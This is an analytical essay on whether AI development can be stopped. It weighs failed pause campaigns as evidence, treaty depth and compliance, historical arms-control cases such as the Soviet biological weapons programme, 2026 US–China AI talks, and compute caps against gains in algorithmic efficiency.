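These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thought in March 2023 that the pause letter had a one in five chance of stopping AI should have moved to about 56% when it failed. But that estimate of the letter's chances is hard to justify, because its own organiser did not expect even a pause.

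The philosopher Deborah Mayo has long argued that evidence for a claim must come from a *severe* test, meaning one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. If AI development can be stopped, a petition with a 2% chance of stopping it has only a 2% chance of showing that the irreversibility claim is false. Ten such petitions, if independent, have a combined chance of 18%, compared with 60% for the serious attempt. Campaigners may have spent years collecting signatures, sincerely hoping to stop AI, but their petition is still a weak test if signatures could not have stopped it.

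In this simple example, severity and the likelihood ratio rise together. Mayo (2025) warns in *Severe Testing* that they can diverge, and gives two reasons, both of which apply to arguments about AI.

A likelihood ratio compares two claims, which may not cover all the possibilities. Suppose we compare only the claims that all swans are black and that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan refutes the first, so the ratio in favour of the second is infinite, even though nobody has checked whether the true figure is 90%, 50% or 30%. Similarly, the failure of the 2023 letter is overwhelming evidence for "nothing can stop AI" over "an open letter can stop AI". But hardly anyone believed the second claim, and the real alternative to irreversibility is that at least one feasible course of action would work. The failed petitions probably seem to be strong evidence largely because irreversibility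 is being compared with a claim that is much easier to refute.

The other reason is that people can make up a claim to fit what has already happened. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that there is always a rival hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". No other hypothesis can fit the facts better. A claim made in 2026 that the pause letter was always going to fail fits perfectly, but after any election someone could also claim that the loser was always going to lose.

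Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's conclusion. They hold that once the data are in, only the likelihoods matter, not how anyone came to test a claim. They can still guard against claims tailored to fit the data by giving them low prior probabilities. Both views lead to much the same practical advice for arguments about AI, which is to ask what a person would have predicted before the effort to slow AI began.

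### If failure confirms, success must count against

A person's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise they could predict which way their mind would change, and should change it now. In the example of the serious attempt, the overall chance of failure is 70%, the average of 100% and 40%. Failure would raise the person's belief in irreversibility to about 71.4%, and a lasting success would lower it to zero. The weighted average is therefore 70% of 71.4%, or 50%, which is the belief the person started with.

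A test can support a belief only if a different result would count against it. A single petition has a 99% chance of failing, which would raise a believer's confidence in irreversibility by half a percentage point. It also has a 1% chance of succeeding, which would reduce that confidence to zero.

People often evade this rule. A commentator might have said in 2023 that the labs' failure to pause proved AI unstoppable. If the labs had paused, the same commentator could fairly have replied that six months was only weak evidence that people can stop AI for long. But if a pause would not have lowered the commentator's belief in irreversibility, the failure to pause should not have raised it.

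As a rough estimate based on the invented breaking rates from the previous section, a completed six-month pause would have lowered belief in irreversibility from 50% to about 44%, ignoring any evidence from the start of the pause. If the pause had a 1% chance of happening, the fact that it didn't happen should have raised that belief by about 0.06 percentage points.

The same rule applies to optimists. If they would have taken a pause in 2023 as a sign that people can stop AI, they should take the lack of one as at least slight evidence that people cannot.

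### What a list of failures leaves out

The second premise, that every attempt has failed, depends on which attempts are counted. Open letters and vetoed bills make the news, but an investor who turns down an AI start-up for fear of regulation does not announce it, and neither does a laboratory director who drops a line of research as too dangerous. An observer in 2026 therefore sees every system that companies released and hardly any of those they decided against. Restraint may be more common than it looks.

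Cases missing from the record could show that some efforts to restrain AI have worked, which would refute the second premise. They could not include a halt by all the leading developers, because that would have been very hard to overlook. We can therefore use the record to judge whether frontier development has ever stopped, though it is a poor guide to how often people hold back.

The list also leaves out many failures, such as forgotten petitions with only forty or so signatures. Adding them would not make it much more persuasive, because each had even less chance of stopping AI than the famous letter.

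A list confined to AI also omits technologies that people did restrain. A footnote to the 2023 letter gives human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of technologies that society has paused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* adds recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists halted some experiments with it around the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference because of possible hazards.

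This list has the opposite bias, because campaigners chose its examples to show that pauses work. The recombinant DNA case is also a precedent only for a temporary pause, since the experiments resumed under safety guidelines and became the basis of an industry. AI Impacts' collection of resisted temptations, described earlier, has a similar bias because it includes only cases of restraint, by design. To estimate how often efforts to stop a technology succeed, researchers would have to decide which efforts qualify before looking at how they turned out, and then count all of them. They would also have to judge whether AI, with so much money behind it, is similar enough to the other technologies for the estimate to apply.

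### When the belief causes the failure

Some efforts to slow AI may fail because people expect them to, as in the self-fulfilling prophecies described earlier. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term, used the bank run as an example, but *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) also gives one closer to the AI race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable, so they arm against each other, which helps cause the war. Merton complained that the prophet then "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the beginning.

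Legislators who are sure that nobody can pause AI raise q, the probability that an effort to slow it fails even if AI can be stopped. If their fatalism raised q from 40% to 90% for the serious attempt, an observer who knew this and saw the attempt fail would raise their belief in irreversibility from 50% to only about 53%, instead of 71%.

However, Merton's bank did fail because of a false belief. Such a belief could in principle make AI unstoppable too, if the people who held it could never give it up. That condition is hard to meet, because politicians change their minds fairly often, especially after an accident or a lost election.

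A prophecy can also defeat itself, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Lawmakers in Washington tried to turn a forecast into one when they quoted Alexandr Wang's essay on the approach of superintelligence in support of a ban. Talk of unstoppable AI could frighten voters into stopping it. Tegmark expects the opposite effect. He told Albergotti that a "disturbing defeatism" was spreading, and compared talk of inevitability to persuading a country that it is bound to lose a war. Both effects are plausible, and we need evidence to tell which is stronger.

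Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of thinking in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach picked out passages and grouped them into themes. Three ideas kept recurring: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

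Both executives and senators voiced the second theme. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the third hearing, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Cory Booker told the first that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly anyone to enforce the law. Leach concludes that the "logic of inevitability" directly affects how these senators see their role in regulating AI.

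Although the quotations are good evidence that senators talked this way, they do little to show that the talk had any effect. Booker used the genie metaphor before Dally did, so he cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony, though he may have heard it from someone else in the industry. Leach did not compare senators' beliefs before and after the hearings, compare senators who attended with those who stayed away, or link the senators' remarks to any vote. The study also relies on one person's reading and on selected examples, and it does not count how often each theme came up. The industry's share of the witnesses is unclear too, because Leach gives it as ten out of 16 in one place and counts 21 witnesses in another.

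Blumenthal's remark can also be read as a prediction that a pause would not happen, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could bring one about. He may have based that prediction on his knowledge of his colleagues. At the same hearing, he had just heard testimony from Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the pause letter. Senators are also unusually well placed to fix the lack of law enforcement he described in the AI gold rush.

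Leach notes that the industry's witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. Both claims could be true if regulation held back American companies while others went ahead. In that case, though, the witnesses were worried about who would lead AI development, and had not shown that nobody could stop it.

To find out whether a belief fulfils itself, a researcher must ask what would have happened if people had believed something else. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs describes experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had exceptional potential. Any later difference in performance between these pupils and the rest therefore measured the effect of the teachers' expectations. Where experiments are impossible, researchers look for other evidence. Economic historians,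 for example, check whether a bank's earlier finances already predicted its failure. If they did, panic explains little of the failure.

Similar methods could work for AI. Researchers could brief a random selection of state legislators on how inspectors might verify a pause, then see whether they backed stricter bills than their colleagues did. They could also check whether lobbying and party control already predict which bills fail. If so, fatalism would explain little. These studies might show that legislators who thought a pause was possible were more willing to vote for one, but they wouldn't show that the pause would have held.

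Survey evidence has a similar limit. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support policies such as slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. We would expect this if people only demand action from governments they think capable of it. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who already want regulation may be more likely to trust the regulators. Trusting a government to regulate AI is also different from believing that it could stop AI.

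### Four kinds of test

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they try to explain a single event, such as why a war broke out, because they cannot rerun history. One method they use is process tracing, the close study of evidence from within a case. Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four kinds of test in 1997, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains what passing or failing each one would show.

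| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly stronger, but unconfirmed | Slightly weaker, but still possible |
| Hoop | Still in the running, but unconfirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, but still possible |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

Four kinds of evidence could bear on the claim that a particular suspect committed a murder. The suspect's dislike of the victim would be a straw in the wind, which supports the claim only weakly. Whether the suspect was in town that night is a hoop test, because a suspect who was abroad cannot have fired the shot, but thousands of innocent people were in town too. Finding the suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun would almost prove the claim, but the lack of such a discovery would do little to clear the suspect, because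 most murderers leave before the police arrive. A clear film of the shooting would be doubly decisive, because it would identify the murderer and clear everyone else.

The failure of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause is weak evidence that AI development is irreversible, and a pause would have been weak evidence that it can be stopped. The outcome of SB 1047 is barely evidence at all, since neither the governor's signature nor his veto would have shown much about whether governments can stop AI.

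A lasting halt to AI development would disprove the claim that it is irreversible and be strong evidence that it can be stopped. No halt has lasted so far, but this does not show that AI development is irreversible, because the same would be true if it could be stopped and nobody had tried very hard.

Another failed campaign to slow AI would not be decisive evidence that its development is irreversible. Discovering that anyone can train a frontier model on a few home computers with free software might be decisive, since no government could police every household. If nobody discovers this, AI might still be unstoppable for other reasons.

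Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, and in a note added in 2019 he welcomed newer Bayesian methods that treat them as points on a continuous scale. A hoop test is tighter when a false claim is less likely to pass it. If the irreversibility claim is false, a petition would still fail 98% of the time and the serious attempt 40% of the time. As the probability of a false claim passing approaches zero, the hoop test becomes doubly decisive. No real attempt could reach zero, because even a treaty backed by every major government might collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. But if such a treaty had only a 5% chance of failing in a world where AI development could be stopped, its failure would raise someone's belief in irreversibility from 50% to 95%.

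## Whether progress on a treaty would settle the question

A treaty strong enough to count as a serious attempt would take years to negotiate, and people would argue about what each step proved long before anyone knew the result. Governments usually begin with talks and perhaps a joint declaration. They then sign a text and ratify it, formally consenting to be bound by it. Inspectors may start work. After that, the parties have to comply even when they must give something up, and keep complying through a crisis or after discovering that somebody has cheated.

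The table gives invented probabilities that the United States and China will get at least as far as each step towards a treaty to halt frontier AI by the end of 2035. As in the earlier table of halts, the observer starts out 20% confident that AI can be stopped. The last column shows which of Van Evera's four tests each step most resembles when used to test the claim that AI can be stopped.

| Step reached | Probability if stoppable | Probability if unstoppable | Belief in stoppability if reached | Belief if not reached | Kind of test |
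|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks about a halt | 80% | 75% | 21% | 17% | Straw in the wind |
| Joint declaration | 60% | 45% | 25% | 15% | Straw in the wind |
| Signature | 40% | 25% | 29% | 17% | Straw in the wind |
| Ratification | 30% | 15% | 33% | 17% | Straw in the wind |
| Inspectors at work | 20% | 6% | 45% | 18% | Between a straw and a smoking gun |
| Compliance at real cost | 15% | 2% | 65% | 18% | Weak smoking gun |
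| Survival of a crisis or violation | 10% | 0.5% | 83% | 18% | Smoking gun |

The probabilities for a world where AI can be stopped are fairly low because governments may have the power to stop it and never use it. The probabilities for a world where it can't be stopped are above zero because a halt that will eventually fail can still begin, and might survive one crisis first. The ratio of the first probability to the second grows at each step, from about 1.1 for talks to 20 for surviving a crisis. Diplomats can sign a treaty even if no one could enforce it, but a government that cannot restrain its own developers would struggle to keep their chips idle under foreign inspection.

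Each row includes the rows above it, so multiplying the ratios together would count the same evidence more than once. An observer who reached 33% at ratification should move only to 45% when inspectors start work.

None of the steps is a hoop test, because failing one would not rule out stopping AI by some means other than a treaty. None is doubly decisive either. Even if a halt survived a crisis, there would still be a 17% chance that the technology is unstoppable and the halt has not failed yet.

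### What governments agreed in 2026

No major agreement of 2026 was about a halt. The diplomacy of that year produced talks and declarations, mostly about sharing information.

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel through which either country could warn the other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so these were not talks about the superintelligence that campaigners want to prohibit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, and the Chinese one uses only "AI".

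The two governments committed to exchange views again in November and to set up the incident channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

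Chinese commentators hoped for more from the November round. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a state-media account, listed questions for the two sides to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report and how quickly, and what happens if it fails to report them. Settling them would have turned a promise to talk into an obligation that a country could break.

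There is little public record of the round. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still said the next dialogue was due that month. Neither government appears to have published an agreed text from the round by early December.

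Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the interview he narrowed this to "no major military operation" being launched without a human, which leaves out the many military decisions that are not major operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. There is no published text, only a declaration that one party has described on television.

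The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is at the same stage but has different signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore keep every promise and still train larger models each year.

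On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not binding and is an earlier step than any in the table, but it sets a deadline, so anyone can check in late November 2027 whether governments met it.

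This progress should barely change anyone's belief about whether AI development is irreversible, because two governments convinced that nobody could stop AI would still have good reason to want a hotline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they announce who will answer the hotline, that will help with safety but will be very little evidence of whether AI development can be halted.

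### Why keeping a promise may show little

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead and defended new limits on China's access to chips. He may well be right that the understanding will last, because it requires neither country to give up anything in the race to build better AI.

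*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, a 1996 paper by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states may keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Other scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had observed that compliance is high and punishment rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. The paper accepts their observation but not their conclusion. It calls a treaty *deep* to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argues that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

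A small model, which is not theirs, shows how this could work. Suppose an agreement of depth d is worth d a year to each of two countries. A country that cheats gains an extra d² before the other notices, then loses the agreement's benefits for k years, a total loss of kd. It gains by cheating if d² is greater than kd, that is, if d is greater than k. The threat of losing the agreement for one year is therefore just enough to deter cheating at depth 1, but at depth 5 the threat must be five years. A halt to frontier AI would be very deep, and a country that secretly reached superintelligence first might be impossible to punish.

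Governments would almost certainly comply with a shallow agreement whether or not AI can be stopped, so their compliance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way. For example, if they agreed not to let computers launch wars on their own and kept to it for ten years, that would not show that they can make a company switch off a profitable training run.

Some deep agreements, however, may be easy to keep. If each country is racing only because it fears that the other will get there first, neither may want to cheat once both are confident that the other has stopped. Such a treaty would greatly change what both countries did while requiring little sacrifice from either. August's view that nobody can risk stopping first fits this case fairly well. Bessent's talk of maintaining a lead fits it less well, since a country that wants to be ahead has a reason to cheat even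 when its rival is honest. So the "real cost" in the table is a convenient sign of an agreement's depth, but the depth itself is how far developers have departed from what they would otherwise have done.

Nobody can directly observe how much a treaty restrains AI development, but researchers could estimate it. They could compare the training runs that companies had planned before the treaty with those they carried out afterwards, and count the chips that stood idle or went to other work. They could also check share prices. If governments sign a treaty to halt frontier AI and chip makers' share prices hardly move, investors probably expect that the treaty will require little or that nobody will keep it.

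### Whether a shallow agreement can deepen

The usual reply is that governments have to start somewhere. Officials who have used a hotline for small incidents may trust it in a large one, and may later accept obligations they would have refused at the outset. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this point in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The commentary from 玉渊谭天 adds that incident reports build up a record of cases, and that regulators need such a record to learn how the risks develop and how to control them.

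Nuclear test bans are a good case for this reply, because the first one was shallow and its parties promised to go further. Negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. They settled in 1963 for the treaty mentioned earlier, which still allowed underground tests. They declared in its preamble that they sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time".

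Both countries tested more nuclear weapons after the treaty than before it, almost all of them underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground explosions to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not come into force until 1990. The Soviet Union last tested a weapon that year, and the United States in 1992. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. Even so, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024.

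Limits on nuclear testing did become stricter after the 1963 treaty, which is evidence against the view that shallow treaties are worthless, but this took about thirty years. Nine years after the treaty, roughly the time from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035, the United States and the Soviet Union were still setting off dozens of nuclear explosions a year between them. The big change came as the Cold War ended, when both had much less reason to test, and it is hard to say how much the early treaty contributed. The treaty may even have delayed a complete ban, since the public worried less about testing once radioactive fallout had declined.

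An AI agreement could go wrong in a similar way. If it stopped companies from releasing stronger models but let them keep training and using those models internally, the most visible part of the problem would go away, and so might the pressure to deal with the rest.

The record of American and Chinese statements on military AI is much shorter. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described two years later covers more kinds of military action, but it doesn't seem any stronger, because neither statement came with inspections or an agreed penalty.

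### A treaty in force and a secret programme

Ratifying a treaty does not guarantee that it will succeed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the three governments formally responsible for keeping the treaty documents.

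The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while it was joining the convention. In the early 1970s the leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly did weapons research. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give a detailed history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

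In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The question stayed open for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped where the victims had been and found that most of them lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

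The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union also had to change much more than the United States to comply. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up when it signed, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to close a programme that it wanted to enlarge. The United States seems to have complied and the Soviet Union did not, as Downs and his colleagues would have predicted.

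Someone who judged by treaty signatures would have concluded in 1975 that the superpowers had stopped developing biological weapons, and would have been wrong for about seventeen years. If governments ratified a halt to AI development in 2028 and one of them cheated as successfully as the Soviet Union did, the rest of the world would still believe the halt was real when the deadline passed at the end of 2035. It might not learn the truth until about 2045, unless the secret system became obvious sooner.

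The case is weaker evidence for the irreversibility claim because it shows that a state can advance a forbidden technology under a treaty without inspections, but not what would have happened with inspections. A large data centre may also be harder to disguise than a laboratory, though that depends on how much computing power the forbidden work needs.

The convention survived Yeltsin's admission and is still in force. A treaty can easily stay in force after a violation if nobody responds to it, so the last row of the table has to refer to the survival of the restraint, not merely of the legal text.

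A better model is the case of the radar station that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American satellites spotted it in 1983. The Soviet government denied for years that it was a violation, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the station. The treaty's limits stayed in place until the United States withdrew in 2002. An AI treaty under which a violation was caught and corrected in this way would be more convincing than one with a spotless record, because a spotless record could mean either that nobody cheated or that the cheating went undetected. However, six years would be a worryingly long time to wait for an admission under an AI treaty.

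### If the talks collapse

If the dialogue between Washington and Beijing breaks down in 2027, that will not prove AI unstoppable, though some people will certainly say it does. The end of one set of talks eliminates very few of the ways governments might stop AI, and the same governments can try again. An international conference on ending nuclear tests broke up in Geneva in January 1962 without a treaty, and governments signed the 1963 treaty about eighteen months later.

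The collapse of treaty talks would still be slight evidence that AI development cannot be stopped. If such talks had a 50% chance of collapsing when development can be stopped and a 55% chance when it cannot, a collapse would lower the estimated chance that it can be stopped from 20% to about 19%.

The reason for the collapse would matter more than the collapse itself. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses and the dialogue ends with it, the cause will be a dispute over tariffs or soybeans, which will not show whether governments can stop AI. A refusal on principle, like the one Kratsios expressed, shows only what the present American administration wants, and a later administration could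 reverse it.

A breakdown in talks would be much more damaging to the stoppability claim if both governments wanted a halt but could not verify it. Suppose they gave their engineers two years and a generous budget to design inspections, and both teams reported that any competent state could evade every scheme they had tried. This would not quite refute the claim, since somebody might invent a better scheme the following year, but people who believe in stoppability should say now that it would weaken their confidence.

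## Whether limits on computing power would settle it

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can police ideas, so most plans for a verifiable halt begin with computing power. The chips that train frontier models are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from only a few factories. The largest training runs have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

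A *compute cap* is a binding limit on the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI. No country had placed one on its own leading developers by December 2026, though some laws contain numbers that are easy to mistake for a cap.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the milder law that Newsom signed a year after his veto, applies to developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Each law imposes paperwork and some real safety duties on developers above its threshold, but neither forbids them to train larger models.

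According to the Longterm Wiki, the research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. None of their developers had broken a limit, so the count doesn't prove that limits on computing power don't work. It doesn't show how many developers would have gone ahead if exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP had been a crime.

### The proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.

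This limit is stricter than it may sound, because people already use models trained with more computing power than it allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both could stay in use, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

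To enforce the cap, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what large groups of chips were doing. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and roughly two weeks to reach 10²², where monitoring begins.

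Like Finke, the drafters think a cap on training would not be enough. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the inspections. Inspectors would interview researchers, listen to whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The drafters consider this practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is much weaker if AI systems can do the research. The drafters acknowledge that governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive.

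Hardly any of the means of enforcing limits on computing power exist. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised in *Import AI 421* an earlier MIRI list of what a halt would require, including inspections of chip factories and the power to shut them down. He concluded that society "does not have the ability to choose to stop" the creation of superintelligence, and urged people to acquire that ability while they could. Society's present inability to stop AI development therefore doesn't show that the development is irreversible.

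### What a successful cap would look like

A cap on computing power, like a treaty, must change what developers do to be evidence that people can stop AI. A cap of 10³⁰ FLOP would probably hold for several years simply because nobody could carry out a training run that large, yet governments could announce full compliance every year. When a cap does constrain developers, training runs cluster just below it and developers push against it, as they would in a deliberate halt but not if progress had stalled on its own.

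If a cap worked, the growth of the largest training runs should also fall below its trend. According to the Longterm Wiki, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate the largest run would grow about 19-fold in two years and 375-fold in four, so the effect of a real cap would soon show up in the data. But growth can also fall below the trend without a cap. OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Research listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to the company's focus on the later stages of training a smaller model. If a cap had come into force that year, the drop would have looked like compliance.

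Inspectors could also use spending to check whether companies were obeying a cap on training. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If governments capped training and this spending kept growing at the same pace, inspectors should ask what the companies were buying. The companies might still be obeying the cap, since they also need chips to serve their customers.

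Progress in capabilities would have to slow too. Researchers could record how quickly scores on a broad index of ability were rising before the cap began, then see whether the rise slowed after it. They would need access to unreleased models, because a company that didn't release its best systems would appear to have slowed down when it hadn't.

Finally, inspectors would have to look for hidden training and not find any. How much this shows depends on how good they are at finding it. Suppose they had a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret programme if one existed. They would have a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of missing it for five years, so finding nothing in that time would reduce an initial 30% probability that a programme exists to about 7%. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, finding nothing for five years would reduce that probability only to about 25%.

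### How AI could advance under a cap

Suppose every developer obeys a cap, but training efficiency keeps tripling each year, the rate mentioned earlier. Researchers multiply the amount of computing by the gain in efficiency to get *effective compute*. For the largest legal run, effective compute would be 9 times its starting level after two years and 243 times after five.

The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher who worked on that estimate, gave a higher one in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is a personal judgement that Ho says could change from day to day. The last column of the table shows how long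 it would take for a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run that needs 10²⁶ today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years | After five years | Time to make up a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 4 times | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 9 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 100 times | 100,000 times | 2 years |
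| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2,500 times | About 300 million times | 1.2 years |

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rate that would close the hundredfold gap in under 14 months. That rate is awkward for the institute's own agreement, which uses the threefold figure, but it also strengthens the drafters' case for limiting research.

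The larger numbers probably exaggerate what would happen under a cap, because researchers measured them while training runs were growing. Some methods work much better at larger scales. In an experiment Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Efficiency measured as runs grew from the smaller size to the larger would have about quadrupled without any new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also says that the measured gains would have been much smaller if computing had not increased. However, the experiment used very small runs, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at the frontier.

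Much of the gain also seems to come from better training data, some of which larger models produce. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called *distillation*. In an early example, researchers kept 97% of a model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. Under the proposed cap, today's large models would still exist, and developers could use them as teachers unless the research ban stopped them. Developers might catch up with today's best models quickly, then find it much harder to surpass them because they would have no stronger teacher.

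Some evidence suggests that AI can advance without larger training runs. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers can also run their existing models for longer or in larger numbers, which a cap on training alone would still allow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

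If a cap held for five years and AI advanced anyway, that would show that governments can enforce a limit on training and that this limit was not enough, though some people would take it as proof that AI is unstoppable. A cap that fell every year might have worked better. But to cancel out a tenfold annual gain, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10¹⁹ after five years, and a single H100 can perform that many operations in under six hours. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the agreement's drafters consider morally undesirable and are not sure is possible.

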